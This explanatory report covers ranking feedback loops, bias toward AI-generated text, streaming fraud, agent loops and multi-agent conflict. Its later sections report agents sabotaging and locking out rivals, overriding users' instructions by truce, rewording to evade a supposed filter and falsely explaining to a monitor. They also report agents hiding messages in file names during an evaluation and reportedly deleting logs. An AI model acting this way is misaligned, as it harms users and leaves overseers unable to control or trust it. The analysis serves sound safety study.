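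Suppose ten equally useful pages explain how to fix a dripping tap. Of every 100 searchers, 50 click the first result, 30 the second and 20 the third, whatever the pages contain. By chance, the top page is the only one with a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Because that page gets the most clicks, the ranker treats the FAQ as a sign of quality and moves pages with FAQs up.

Meanwhile, the programs that write the other pages copy the winner. Two add an FAQ after the first round and the other seven after the second:

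| Round | Pages with an FAQ | Average clicks with an FAQ | Average clicks without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | no such pages |

By the third round, every page is longer but no more useful. The FAQ no longer gives any page an advantage, so the programs copy whatever else the top-ranked page has.

Pages with FAQs got more clicks in round 2 because the ranker had put them where people click, which made it look as if people wanted FAQs. Showing the pages in random order to a small share of searchers could reveal the error. Each page would then average 10 clicks, with or without an FAQ.

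### Copying the winner

Researchers study this behaviour in ranking competitions, in which authors write documents for a search query, see how a ranker orders them, and revise them for the next round. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such contests, reports that students in the earliest controlled competitions copied the documents that had ranked highest in previous rounds. This copying makes the documents more alike. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that it also happens when people compete with language-model agents and when agents compete only with each other.

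Language models are also good at these contests. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested bots in competitions against students. The bots rewrote documents to rank higher without knowing how the ranker worked, and the best ones compared well with both the students and an earlier automatic method. The agents in *RLRF* (2025) trained on the ranker's feedback and outperformed agents that had only a prompt and a few examples.

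Such an agent can adapt without a person choosing each change, so the writing side of the loop can be fully automatic. But *RLRF* focuses on content authors' strategies rather than on changes to the ranker. For the two sides to keep adapting to each other, the ranker would also have to keep retraining in response.

### Do search models favour machine-written text?

A ranker might rank generated text higher even if nobody has tuned the text to it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had a language model reword 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning, then ran searches on the human and machine versions together. Human judges nearly always considered the two versions equally relevant in a sample of 100 pairs, so an unbiased ranker should put each version first about equally often.

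The researchers tested four neural search models, which compare the meaning of a query with the meaning of each passage. All four tended to rank the machine versions higher. In the most extreme case, the top result was a relevant human passage for 18.6% of the Wikipedia questions and a relevant machine passage for 31.6%. The difference of 13 percentage points is 51.8% of the average of the two figures. By the same measure, the smallest gap was 7.1%. Programs that re-sort the first results showed gaps of up to 67.3%. The researchers called this tendency "source bias".

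*Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed the bias to predictability. Language models tend to choose likely words, and many search models are built on language models, so these search models might score predictable text higher. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested this by measuring how predictable each passage was to the search model itself. The more predictable version in a pair scored higher only about half the time, no better than chance.

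Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original gaps but noticed that all four models had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. They therefore tested models before and after different kinds of training. The results for one model, Contriever, show how much the training matters. The percentages are the relative gaps at the top of the results:

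| Training with relevance labels | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% towards human | 17.7% towards human |
| MS MARCO | 25.5% towards machine | 22.6% towards machine |
| Human passages from the same collection | 16.5% towards machine | 96.4% towards human |
| Machine versions of those passages | 57.1% towards machine | 49.7% towards machine |

The original result therefore holds for models trained on MS MARCO, but not for neural search models in general. The result still matters in practice because MS MARCO is the usual training set for the strongest models.

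A larger test supports this conclusion. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 search models on 14 data sets. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-generated text in all 70 tests, although nine of the differences were not statistically significant. Results were mixed for general-purpose models and those trained without relevance labels.

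The size of the bias varied widely. The researchers measured each source's share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher positions. In a typical case, machine passages took about 54% and human passages 46%. In the most extreme case, the split was 67% to 33%.

Huang, Bi and colleagues suggest that models learn the bias from the relevance labels. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same ways. A model can therefore learn to use style as a shortcut for relevance. But predictability alone explains very little, since its correlation with the models' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03. Valentini (2026) similarly found in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that search models learn to prefer certain document features regardless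 of relevance.

Older search methods, which match words, mostly favoured human text in the 2023 study. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that these methods favoured human documents when people wrote the query, but machine documents when a language model rephrased it, because the wording matched more closely. An AI assistant that writes its own search queries could therefore find more machine-written text even with a search method that has no built-in bias.

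### When the ranker trains on generated text

The bias could become a feedback loop if generated pages rank higher, gather more clicks and then make up more of the next ranker's training data. Xion and Nejdl warn of this because training on machine text usually shifted their models towards favouring it. But after training on machine versions of the Wikipedia passages, two of the four models only slightly favoured machine text, and one still favoured human text.

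In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied the whole loop between users, data and a recommender. Generated items first joined the candidates for recommendation, then entered users' histories, and finally became training data. In experiments on three data sets, the bias towards generated items grew as they moved through the loop. This is good evidence that the loop can amplify itself, but editors, changing tastes and new human work could weaken the effect in a live service.

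Developers can break the loop during training. Dai and colleagues added a penalty whenever a model scored a machine passage above its human original. Without the penalty, one model had a 47% gap in favour of machine text. A moderate penalty produced a 15% gap in favour of human text, and the strongest penalty widened that to 135%. Developers therefore have to decide what balance is fair. They also need matching human and machine passages to train on. Huang, Bi and colleagues instead reduced the bias by choosing training examples with more similar styles and by removing the part of the model's output associated with style.

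Images and video may present the same problem. Xion and Nejdl cite studies in which search models favoured AI-generated images and videos over human-made ones. Those studies tested search models, so they don't show how much generated material social platforms recommend, or whether its makers adapt to the platforms automatically.

### Influencing AI search answers

An AI search tool typically retrieves pages, then uses a language model to write an answer from them. A publisher can influence the answer only if the retriever ranks its page highly and the language model uses it.

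*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* found that retrievers favour short documents, names that are repeated or appear early, and wording that matches the query. If someone asks who founded a company, a short page that opens with the company's name, repeats it and echoes the question could outrank a longer page that names the founder. When the researchers combined several such features in an artificial document without the answer, the retrievers chose the document with the answer over it less than 10% of the time. Misleading documents that ranked highly could then mislead the language model that wrote the response.

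Language models also tend to choose machine-written text when they compare options. In *AI-AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave several models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the machine-written version more often than human participants did, especially for products, according to heise online's *AI systems prefer their own texts*. The human comparison matters because the machine-written texts might simply have been better.

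A shop whose customers use AI assistants therefore has a reason to let a model write its product descriptions, just as job applicants have a reason to use the employer's model. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* describes a similar incentive in science, where researchers who suspect that reviewers use language models to assess papers have a reason to write for those models.

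These experiments make manipulation plausible, but they tested retrievers and language models under controlled conditions. A commercial search tool may also check a site's reputation or compare several sources, so the 10% figure doesn't predict how often manipulating one would succeed.

### Why mass production pays

A publisher doesn't need to know how a ranking system scores pages if they are cheap enough to produce in bulk. Suppose a generated page costs 2 cents, and one in 1,000 ranks well enough to earn $100 from advertising. A thousand pages then cost $20 and bring in $100. As with spam, better filtering may only lead publishers to produce more pages, as long as each one costs little enough.

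Rankings also show the publisher which pages to imitate. A program could automate this adaptation by testing thousands of variations, keeping the few that attract visitors and producing more like them. If the publisher simply orders more pages because the last batch made money, a person is driving the growth, even though programs write the pages.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, from North Carolina, generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used bot accounts to stream them billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026).

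Smith needed so many songs because streaming services would have noticed unusually heavy play of a single track, according to The Washington Times (2026). If each play paid 0.4 cents, for example, he would have needed 2 billion plays to collect $8 million. Across 200,000 songs, that is 10,000 plays each.

The money came at the expense of other musicians. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all plays. If a service has $1 million to share and 100 million genuine plays, each play earns 1 cent. Adding 2 million bot plays lowers that to about 0.98 cents, and the fraudster receives about $19,600 that would have gone to genuine artists. The service still pays out $1 million in total, however much of it goes to fraudsters.

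Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith also agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. The Department of Justice describes the case as the first criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

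Smith wanted the plays, so the fraud was not a runaway loop. Spreading them over many songs was a move in an adaptive race with fraud detectors, but Smith chose that tactic himself, and the programs carried it out.

### Many uploads, few listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes unusually detailed figures on generated music. AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). They first passed half in June 2026. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

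Generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If their share is 2% and the 85% figure still applies, 200 of every 10,000 plays are of generated tracks, and only about 30 of those are genuine.

AI-generated tracks can reach many people even when they make up a small share of listening. Of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In a separate survey across eight countries, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. Because the two groups differ, the figures can't show exactly how many listeners are mistaken.

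All the upload and playlist figures depend on Deezer's own detector, which may miss some generated tracks and wrongly flag human-made ones. Deezer also sells the technology to other companies, so it benefits from concern about generated music. But other services receive unwanted uploads in bulk too. One reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

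### What streaming services changed

Deezer began labelling generated music in June 2025. It also keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. This breaks the recommendation loop for those tracks, because they no longer get plays from recommendations that could lead to further recommendations. Deezer withholds royalties for fraudulent plays as well.

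The uploads kept growing despite these measures, perhaps because fraudsters supply their own listeners and don't need recommendations. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or had gone unstreamed for six months, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). A fraudster could keep a track online by having a bot play it occasionally, but those plays would give the fraud detector more evidence. Deezer also plans to let users hide generated music from their search results before the end of 2026.

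Tidal, another streaming service, won't pay royalties for music that is 100% AI-generated, but it will keep such music available and label it, according to 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI-generated music*. The rule gives uploaders a reason to disguise generated songs or add a small human contribution, so its effect will depend on how well Tidal can detect such songs.

### Has quality fallen?

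These studies and company figures don't establish whether search results or music recommendations have become worse. In the Deezer survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to lead to more low-quality, generic music on streaming services, but this is an opinion about the future. In an earlier blind test for Deezer, 97% of participants couldn't distinguish two AI songs from a human one, though that doesn't mean they liked the songs equally.

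More machine-written text in search results doesn't necessarily make the answers worse either. In a study by Dai and colleagues, people compared human passages with machine versions of them and rated 86% to 90% of the pairs as equal in quality. But those machine versions were based on sound human originals. A program that writes a page from scratch may get the facts wrong, and a page written only to rank well may leave out the answer.

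A service's own statistics can hide a decline in quality. If it tests a new ranker on clicks that the old ranker produced, the test favours whatever the old one promoted. In the dripping tap example, the clicks from round 2 would suggest that every good page has an FAQ. To measure quality independently, researchers could ask people to judge the results for a fixed set of queries every year, without telling them which ranker chose the pages or whether a machine wrote them.

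## Why do conversations between AI agents fail to end?

Conversations between AI agents can fail to end because each message prompts a reply and neither agent has a rule for stopping. But in the best-documented test, two agents told to keep answering each other stopped on their own after about an hour. The popular stories of endless, expensive loops either lack a reliable source or involve only one agent.

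### How an agent runs

A language model produces text in response to text, then does nothing until it receives more. An agent is a program that runs the model repeatedly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The model chooses a next step, and the program carries it out with a tool such as a web search, then adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle ends when the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

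In many agents, the model determines when the task is complete. The program keeps running as long as the model's output contains another tool call, and nothing else ends the run unless the program has a separate limit.

An agent also needs something to start it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program. An incoming chat message or email can start such an agent, as can a scheduled job or a "heartbeat", which by default makes the agent go through a checklist every 30 minutes. The agent keeps notes in files that the model can read later, so a task can continue for days after the conversation in which it began.

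### Why there is no natural last message

Developers tune language models for conversations with people, as Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) note in *Echoing*. The model answers every message, and the person ends the conversation by not writing again. If a second agent takes the person's place, neither side stops replying. When one agent writes "Thanks, goodbye", the other answers that too. As with two out-of-office programs, each message triggers one more, so the loop gain is 1.

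An agent can't end a conversation just by announcing that it is over. In the OpenClaw study, an agent called Ash wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute incoming messages.

Developers can give a model a way to stay silent. If the model finds nothing to do during an OpenClaw heartbeat, it returns a fixed code, which the software discards. Other systems include a tool for ending the conversation, or they stop it after a set number of messages.

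A conversation also becomes more expensive as it continues, because the model typically rereads all of it before each reply. Companies measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If every message is 200 tokens long, the totals are:

| Messages | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 990,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 99,900,000 |

When an agent rereads the whole conversation before each reply, ten times as many messages require about a hundred times as much reading. Although the exchange repeats, each reply requires more reading than the last until the agent shortens its history or the conversation exceeds what the model can process at once.

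Even a single agent can use a lot of tokens by rereading. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a "goal mode" in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, even when the agent is only waiting. Each time it checks whether the wait is over, the model can reread hundreds of thousands of tokens. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of the tokens read. Some of those 52 may have had larger tasks, so the figure doesn't show how many tokens were wasted.

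### Four attempts to start a loop

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and extensive control over their own virtual computers. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, tried four times to trap two of them, Ash and Flux, in a loop.

The researcher first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently changed file, checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and then stopped.

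Next, the researcher asked Ash to monitor a file and record the time of each check in that same file, so that every check would change the file. Ash avoided getting stuck in this loop, but it started two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a termination condition. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and difficulty stopping the programs among the risks. But it left the first two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

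For the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

Finally, the researcher told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Because every reply included a question, the agents lost the usual opportunities to stop. Without being asked, they designed rules for coordinating with each other. After about an hour, they shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going.

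In their revised report, Shapira and colleagues say that the relay lasted one hour and that the agents stopped it themselves. It has a reputation for lasting much longer, and the first version of the paper reported that it had continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before the owner intervened. Even that many tokens would be cheap, costing 18 cents at $3 per million, for example.

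The background programs could be a greater problem than the relay because they produce no conversation for an owner to notice. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages. Each of these loops runs within one system, but a forgotten job like Flux's could restart an exchange between two agents long after the original task ended.

A missing termination condition also caused trouble in ordinary use. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered. The researchers revised the instruction over several days before it worked. They told the agent to devise a way to keep track of its replies, and eventually limited it to unread mail.

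### The loop that a person kept going

The researchers got the idea for these tests from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. The exchange probably had a loop gain below 1, so each prompt set off a few replies that would have died out without another prompt.

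The owner could see that the agents were talking but not what kept the conversation going. As with the Wikipedia bots, an observer has to know what triggered each action. A simple test would have been to keep everyone else out of the conversation and see whether it continued.

Agents in the study more often stopped too soon than ran on too long. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act independently. But a software fault often caused scheduled jobs to fail during the first part of the study, which may have made the agents seem less persistent than they were. The researchers were also trying to find possible failures rather than measure how often they occur, so four attempts with one pair of agents can't show how long a typical conversation lasts.

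### How agents slip out of their roles

A conversation can go wrong even if it ends on time. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied "echoing", in which an agent abandons its assigned role and talks like its partner. In one example, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer started writing as if it worked for the hotel. The hotel's agent carried on as normal and accepted the package the customer's agent proposed. A human guest would probably have noticed the confusion.

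The researchers tested 66 combinations of models and settings in more than 2,500 conversations. Most involved a customer and a seller negotiating over a car, a hotel room or business supplies. How often echoing occurred depended heavily on the customer's model and the type of sale:

| Customer's model | Lowest and highest rate across the three types of sale |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
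| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

Larger models didn't always echo less. Two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, echoed in only about 9% and 12% of conversations. Echoing was less common overall in medical consultations, perhaps because the roles of doctor and patient are easier to keep apart.

GPT-4o classified which conversations contained echoing. It agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time in a sample of 150, so small differences between models may be due to classification errors.

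Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as a conversation continued. This may be because the agent's instructions come at the beginning, while its partner's messages make up a growing share of what the model reads. The researchers suspected that the model's attention to its role fades, but they didn't examine the models' internal workings. They also didn't test whether echoing by one agent makes the other more likely to echo, which would make echoing a feedback loop.

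Each agent in the experiment had a tool for ending the conversation, which otherwise ended once both had taken at least 12 turns. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. Conversations with echoing were only slightly longer than those without it (9.6 turns versus 8.7), so the experiment doesn't show that agents fail to stop talking. A company that counted only completed deals would miss the echoing, even though its agent might have accepted poor terms.

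Most remedies had a limited effect. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and having them reason more made no difference. Telling an agent that it represented only the customer helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns disrupted the conversation.

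Requiring each agent to state its role with every reply worked best, with echoing in about 9% of conversations. But the researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models because of technical problems with Gemini. Gemini had the highest echoing rate, so leaving it out accounts for part of the apparent improvement.

Two copies of the same model can also drift toward the same subjects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies that were given no task. The copies nearly always turned to philosophical questions about consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some conversations ended in emojis or almost empty messages. The conversations had a set length, so they don't show whether the models would eventually have stopped.

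### Unbounded loops in agent code

Hou and colleagues searched for missing limits in the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. Their program traced every path by which a model's output could lead to another model call or tool call, then checked whether a limit covered it. This produced 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects:

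| What repeats | Unbounded loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Chat between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages fed back into the system | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

One of the 47 projects was a virtual assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the assistant's program adds a message requesting a real answer and runs the model again. This repeats for as long as the answers are empty, and the model's input gets longer each time.

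Only 14 of the loops involve agents chatting with one another. They occur in 13 projects, or about one project in 500. Most of the other loops could run out of control with just one agent and its tools.

The scan doesn't measure how often agents get stuck, because the researchers read the code without running it. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but some may never fail. The NVIDIA assistant may always get a usable answer on the second attempt, so the missing limit would do no harm. Another project might run thousands of times a day and get stuck regularly. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would need to know how many times each program ran and how many of those runs failed to end.

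The scan also missed at least seven loops that two methods based on language models found. It covered only Python projects built with eight common toolkits, and it couldn't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress.

Some of the projects set limits in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most five steps, and another checks it and sends it back. If nobody limits the number of drafts, the pair can continue forever even though the writer never exceeds five steps per draft. A limit of ten drafts would hold the writer to 50 steps in total.

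### Three expensive stories

In the best-known story of a loop between agents, a market-research system reportedly spent $47,000 in 11 days in November 2025. One agent wrote an analysis, another asked for more, and the first provided it. If the story is accurate, this was a loop between two automated systems, because either agent could have ended the exchange by stopping.

PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* traces the story to several posts that seem to share one original author. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, found no named company and no conventional incident report, though it thinks the dollar figure appears genuine. The weekly spending given in the posts ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, because it covers four weeks rather than 11 days and adds up to only about $25,700. The remaining $21,300 of the reported total would have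 to come from a further period, and it is unclear when the 11 days began.

A better-sourced case comes from a report by Google's security business Mandiant, which Pogorelec (2026) covers in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial company had set an accounting agent to correct anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls to outside services in under an hour, running up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupting live transactions.

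This was a runaway agent, but not a feedback loop between systems. The corrupted value made the formatting tool fail, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent's retries made further failures more likely, as they would in a retry storm.

The third story is the least certain. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that a Codex agent was asked on 10 July 2026 to check a product's user interface and started 826 further tasks. These spread into security, auditing and release work and cost an estimated $78,000. Cross doesn't name the user, but says that the user disclosed no protections against overspending and that the agent had deleted most of its logs. The story remains unconfirmed without a statement from the user or OpenAI, or records that others can examine.

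Even if it is true, 826 tasks don't necessarily form a loop. One agent could have started them all from a single long list. It would be an escalating loop if the results of finished tasks had led the agent to start more, but that is hard to establish because the logs are missing.

| Story | Loop between systems? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $47,000 market research | Yes, as described | Posts with no named company |
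| $50,000 accounting | No, one agent and its tools | Mandiant report, unnamed company |
| $78,000 Codex tasks | Unclear | News article with no named user |

### Stopping before the next call

A spending alert may arrive too late to stop a fast agent. Churchill recommends checking a budget before each paid call, so that the agent halts and alerts a person when the next call would exceed it. The accounting agent's calls averaged about $3.30 each, so a $100 budget would have stopped it after about 30 calls.

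PolicyLayer also suggests counting the exchanges between each pair of agents. As with crawlers, a limit on either side is enough. The right limit depends on the task, because negotiating a complicated contract may take hundreds of messages, far more than an exchange of thanks, which should stop after one.

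## What happens when AI agents collide in a shared system?

AI agents that share a system may sabotage one another, flood the system with requests, or agree on terms that suit the agents better than the people affected. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, all of which used its own Claude models. In real software projects, the documented collisions are mostly one-off accidents in which one agent overwrites another's files.

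### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test with three copies of the same model. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and all three could change a Python program on a fourth machine. One copy had instructions to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

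At most one agent could end up with its version in place. With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and the conflict escalated:

1. One agent installs its version of the program, and another replaces it, as its own instructions require.
2. The first agent finds its work gone and takes this for hostility.
3. It protects its version, for example with a script that watches the program and restores it.
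4. The others find that their versions keep disappearing. They write scripts that shut down their rivals' programs, and disguise their own to avoid the same treatment.
5. One agent takes away the others' access to the machine.

The first two steps could continue as a repeating loop, as when Wikipedia bots kept undoing each other's edits. The later steps make the loop escalate, because each defence looks like an attack to the other side. The word "paranoid" in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* fits only the beginning, when the agents wrongly suspected sabotage. Once they had retaliated, their rivals really were working against them.

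Scripts also speed up the loop. If two agents each leave a script that checks the program every five seconds and reinstalls that agent's version, the scripts can replace the program 24 times a minute, or 5,760 times in four hours, without the models producing any more text.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all three agreed on a solution (truce), or the episode never settled.

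| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force first and then a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some after one agent had used force |

In many of the truces, the agents left notes apologising, removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic says the older models failed partly because they could not consider what the other agents were trying to do.

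The 98% figure, about 118 of 120 episodes, makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and concluded that more skilled models can use force sooner without coordinating any better. On a live service, a lockout could do damage long before the truce. A count of final outcomes leaves out that damage, so a fairer comparison would also include how many episodes involved a lockout at any point and how long it lasted.

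Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) raises this objection in its title. Two of the three instructions had to fail, but the agents had no authority to choose which. In other truces, the agents rightly left that choice to a person by stopping to ask.

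It is also unclear why Mythos 5 made peace so often. A LessWrong post with the same title as Anthropic's study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether the behaviour emerged on its own or Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. If it came from training, other developers' models may not share it, however capable they are.

### A fight that nobody designed

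The experiment can't show how often agents come into conflict, because the researchers gave them incompatible instructions. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out, which a cautious operator wouldn't allow. Anthropic says the test was inspired by behaviour in a real deployment, but doesn't describe that deployment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes one real fight between agents. Anthropic had set agents to work on mathematics problems, and a fault sometimes started several of them in the same directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of the agents shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own with disguised names, decoys and background scripts. This deployment may have inspired the experiment, but Anthropic doesn't make the connection.

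The maths agents had no conflicting instructions, and one could solve its problem without preventing another from solving its own, so the shared resources were enough to start the fight. Some agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of certain words, so they changed their vocabulary. That couldn't have helped, because the other agents were stopping them.

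Anthropic found this one case while monitoring most of its internal use of the model, and calls such fights very rare. But most of the agents it monitored presumably had a workspace to themselves. To estimate the risk for agents that share one, researchers would need to count how many agents shared a workspace and how many of those fought.

### Tests with other models

There is little evidence from outside Anthropic. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent is about to run out of memory on a shared server. It permanently shuts down a competing script and gives the monitoring system a false explanation. In another scenario, an agent reviews the work of two programs, and three rejections in a row shut a program down permanently. The agent keeps rejecting the work of the program that makes no mistakes and protects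 an unreliable one built on a language model. The competing programs in these scenarios are scripts that don't retaliate, so the scenarios illustrate how a conflict starts but not the feedback loop that follows.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* mentions a related finding that the security company Dreadnode presented in August 2026: models may try to change code to defeat competing systems if their permissions are too loose. This supports the view that permissions matter, but ThaiCERT's summary is second-hand and gives no figures.

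The clearest case with another developer's models involves too much cooperation. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation and used file names as a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. If each agent that joins makes the next more likely to join, the feedback is amplifying.

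The strength of that effect is uncertain. Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models less inclined to refuse. However, the agents set the board up again after OpenAI once cleared it without noticing what it was.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

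Agents can overwhelm a shared system without being hostile. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

At that rate one agent makes 108,000 requests an hour, so ten agents would need a little over two hours to reach 2.4 million. The incentive is easy to see if the next free place goes to whichever request arrives first. An agent's chance of getting it is then roughly its share of all requests. With ten agents:

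| Requests per second | First agent's chance | Each other agent's chance | Total requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends 1 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| First agent sends 30, the others 1 | 77% | 2.6% | 39 |
| Everyone sends 30 | 10% | 10% | 300 |

Once all ten agents have sped up, none is better off, and the system must handle 30 times as many requests. Unlike a retry storm, this can continue even if the requests cause no failures, because an agent that slowed down alone would lose nearly all its chances.

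The flood may have been an escalating loop, in which agents sped up because others were beating them to free places. Or each agent may have chosen a very high rate from the start, in which case they were making the same mistake separately. It's unclear from Anthropic's description which happened. Running one agent alone on the same queue would help to tell.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it notes that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. The system's owner could also remove the incentive to send repeated requests by giving each agent a numbered ticket and serving them in order.

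### Why copies make the same choice

Different people facing a crowded queue would try different things. Some would wait, some would complain and a few would push in. Copies of one model are much more likely to do the same thing, because they differ only in what they have read so far and in the software around them. Anthropic gives several examples:

- Thirty agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with exactly the same name.
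- Agents with complete freedom to choose a subject for a short story repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When a group of agents had to make something impressive, more than half built one of two things: a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

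In the job queue, this similarity removes the slow start that a mixed group might have. If one person in ten starts asking 30 times a second, the owner can spot the unusual activity and block that user, but if ten copies start within the same minute, the system is overloaded before anyone has any warning.

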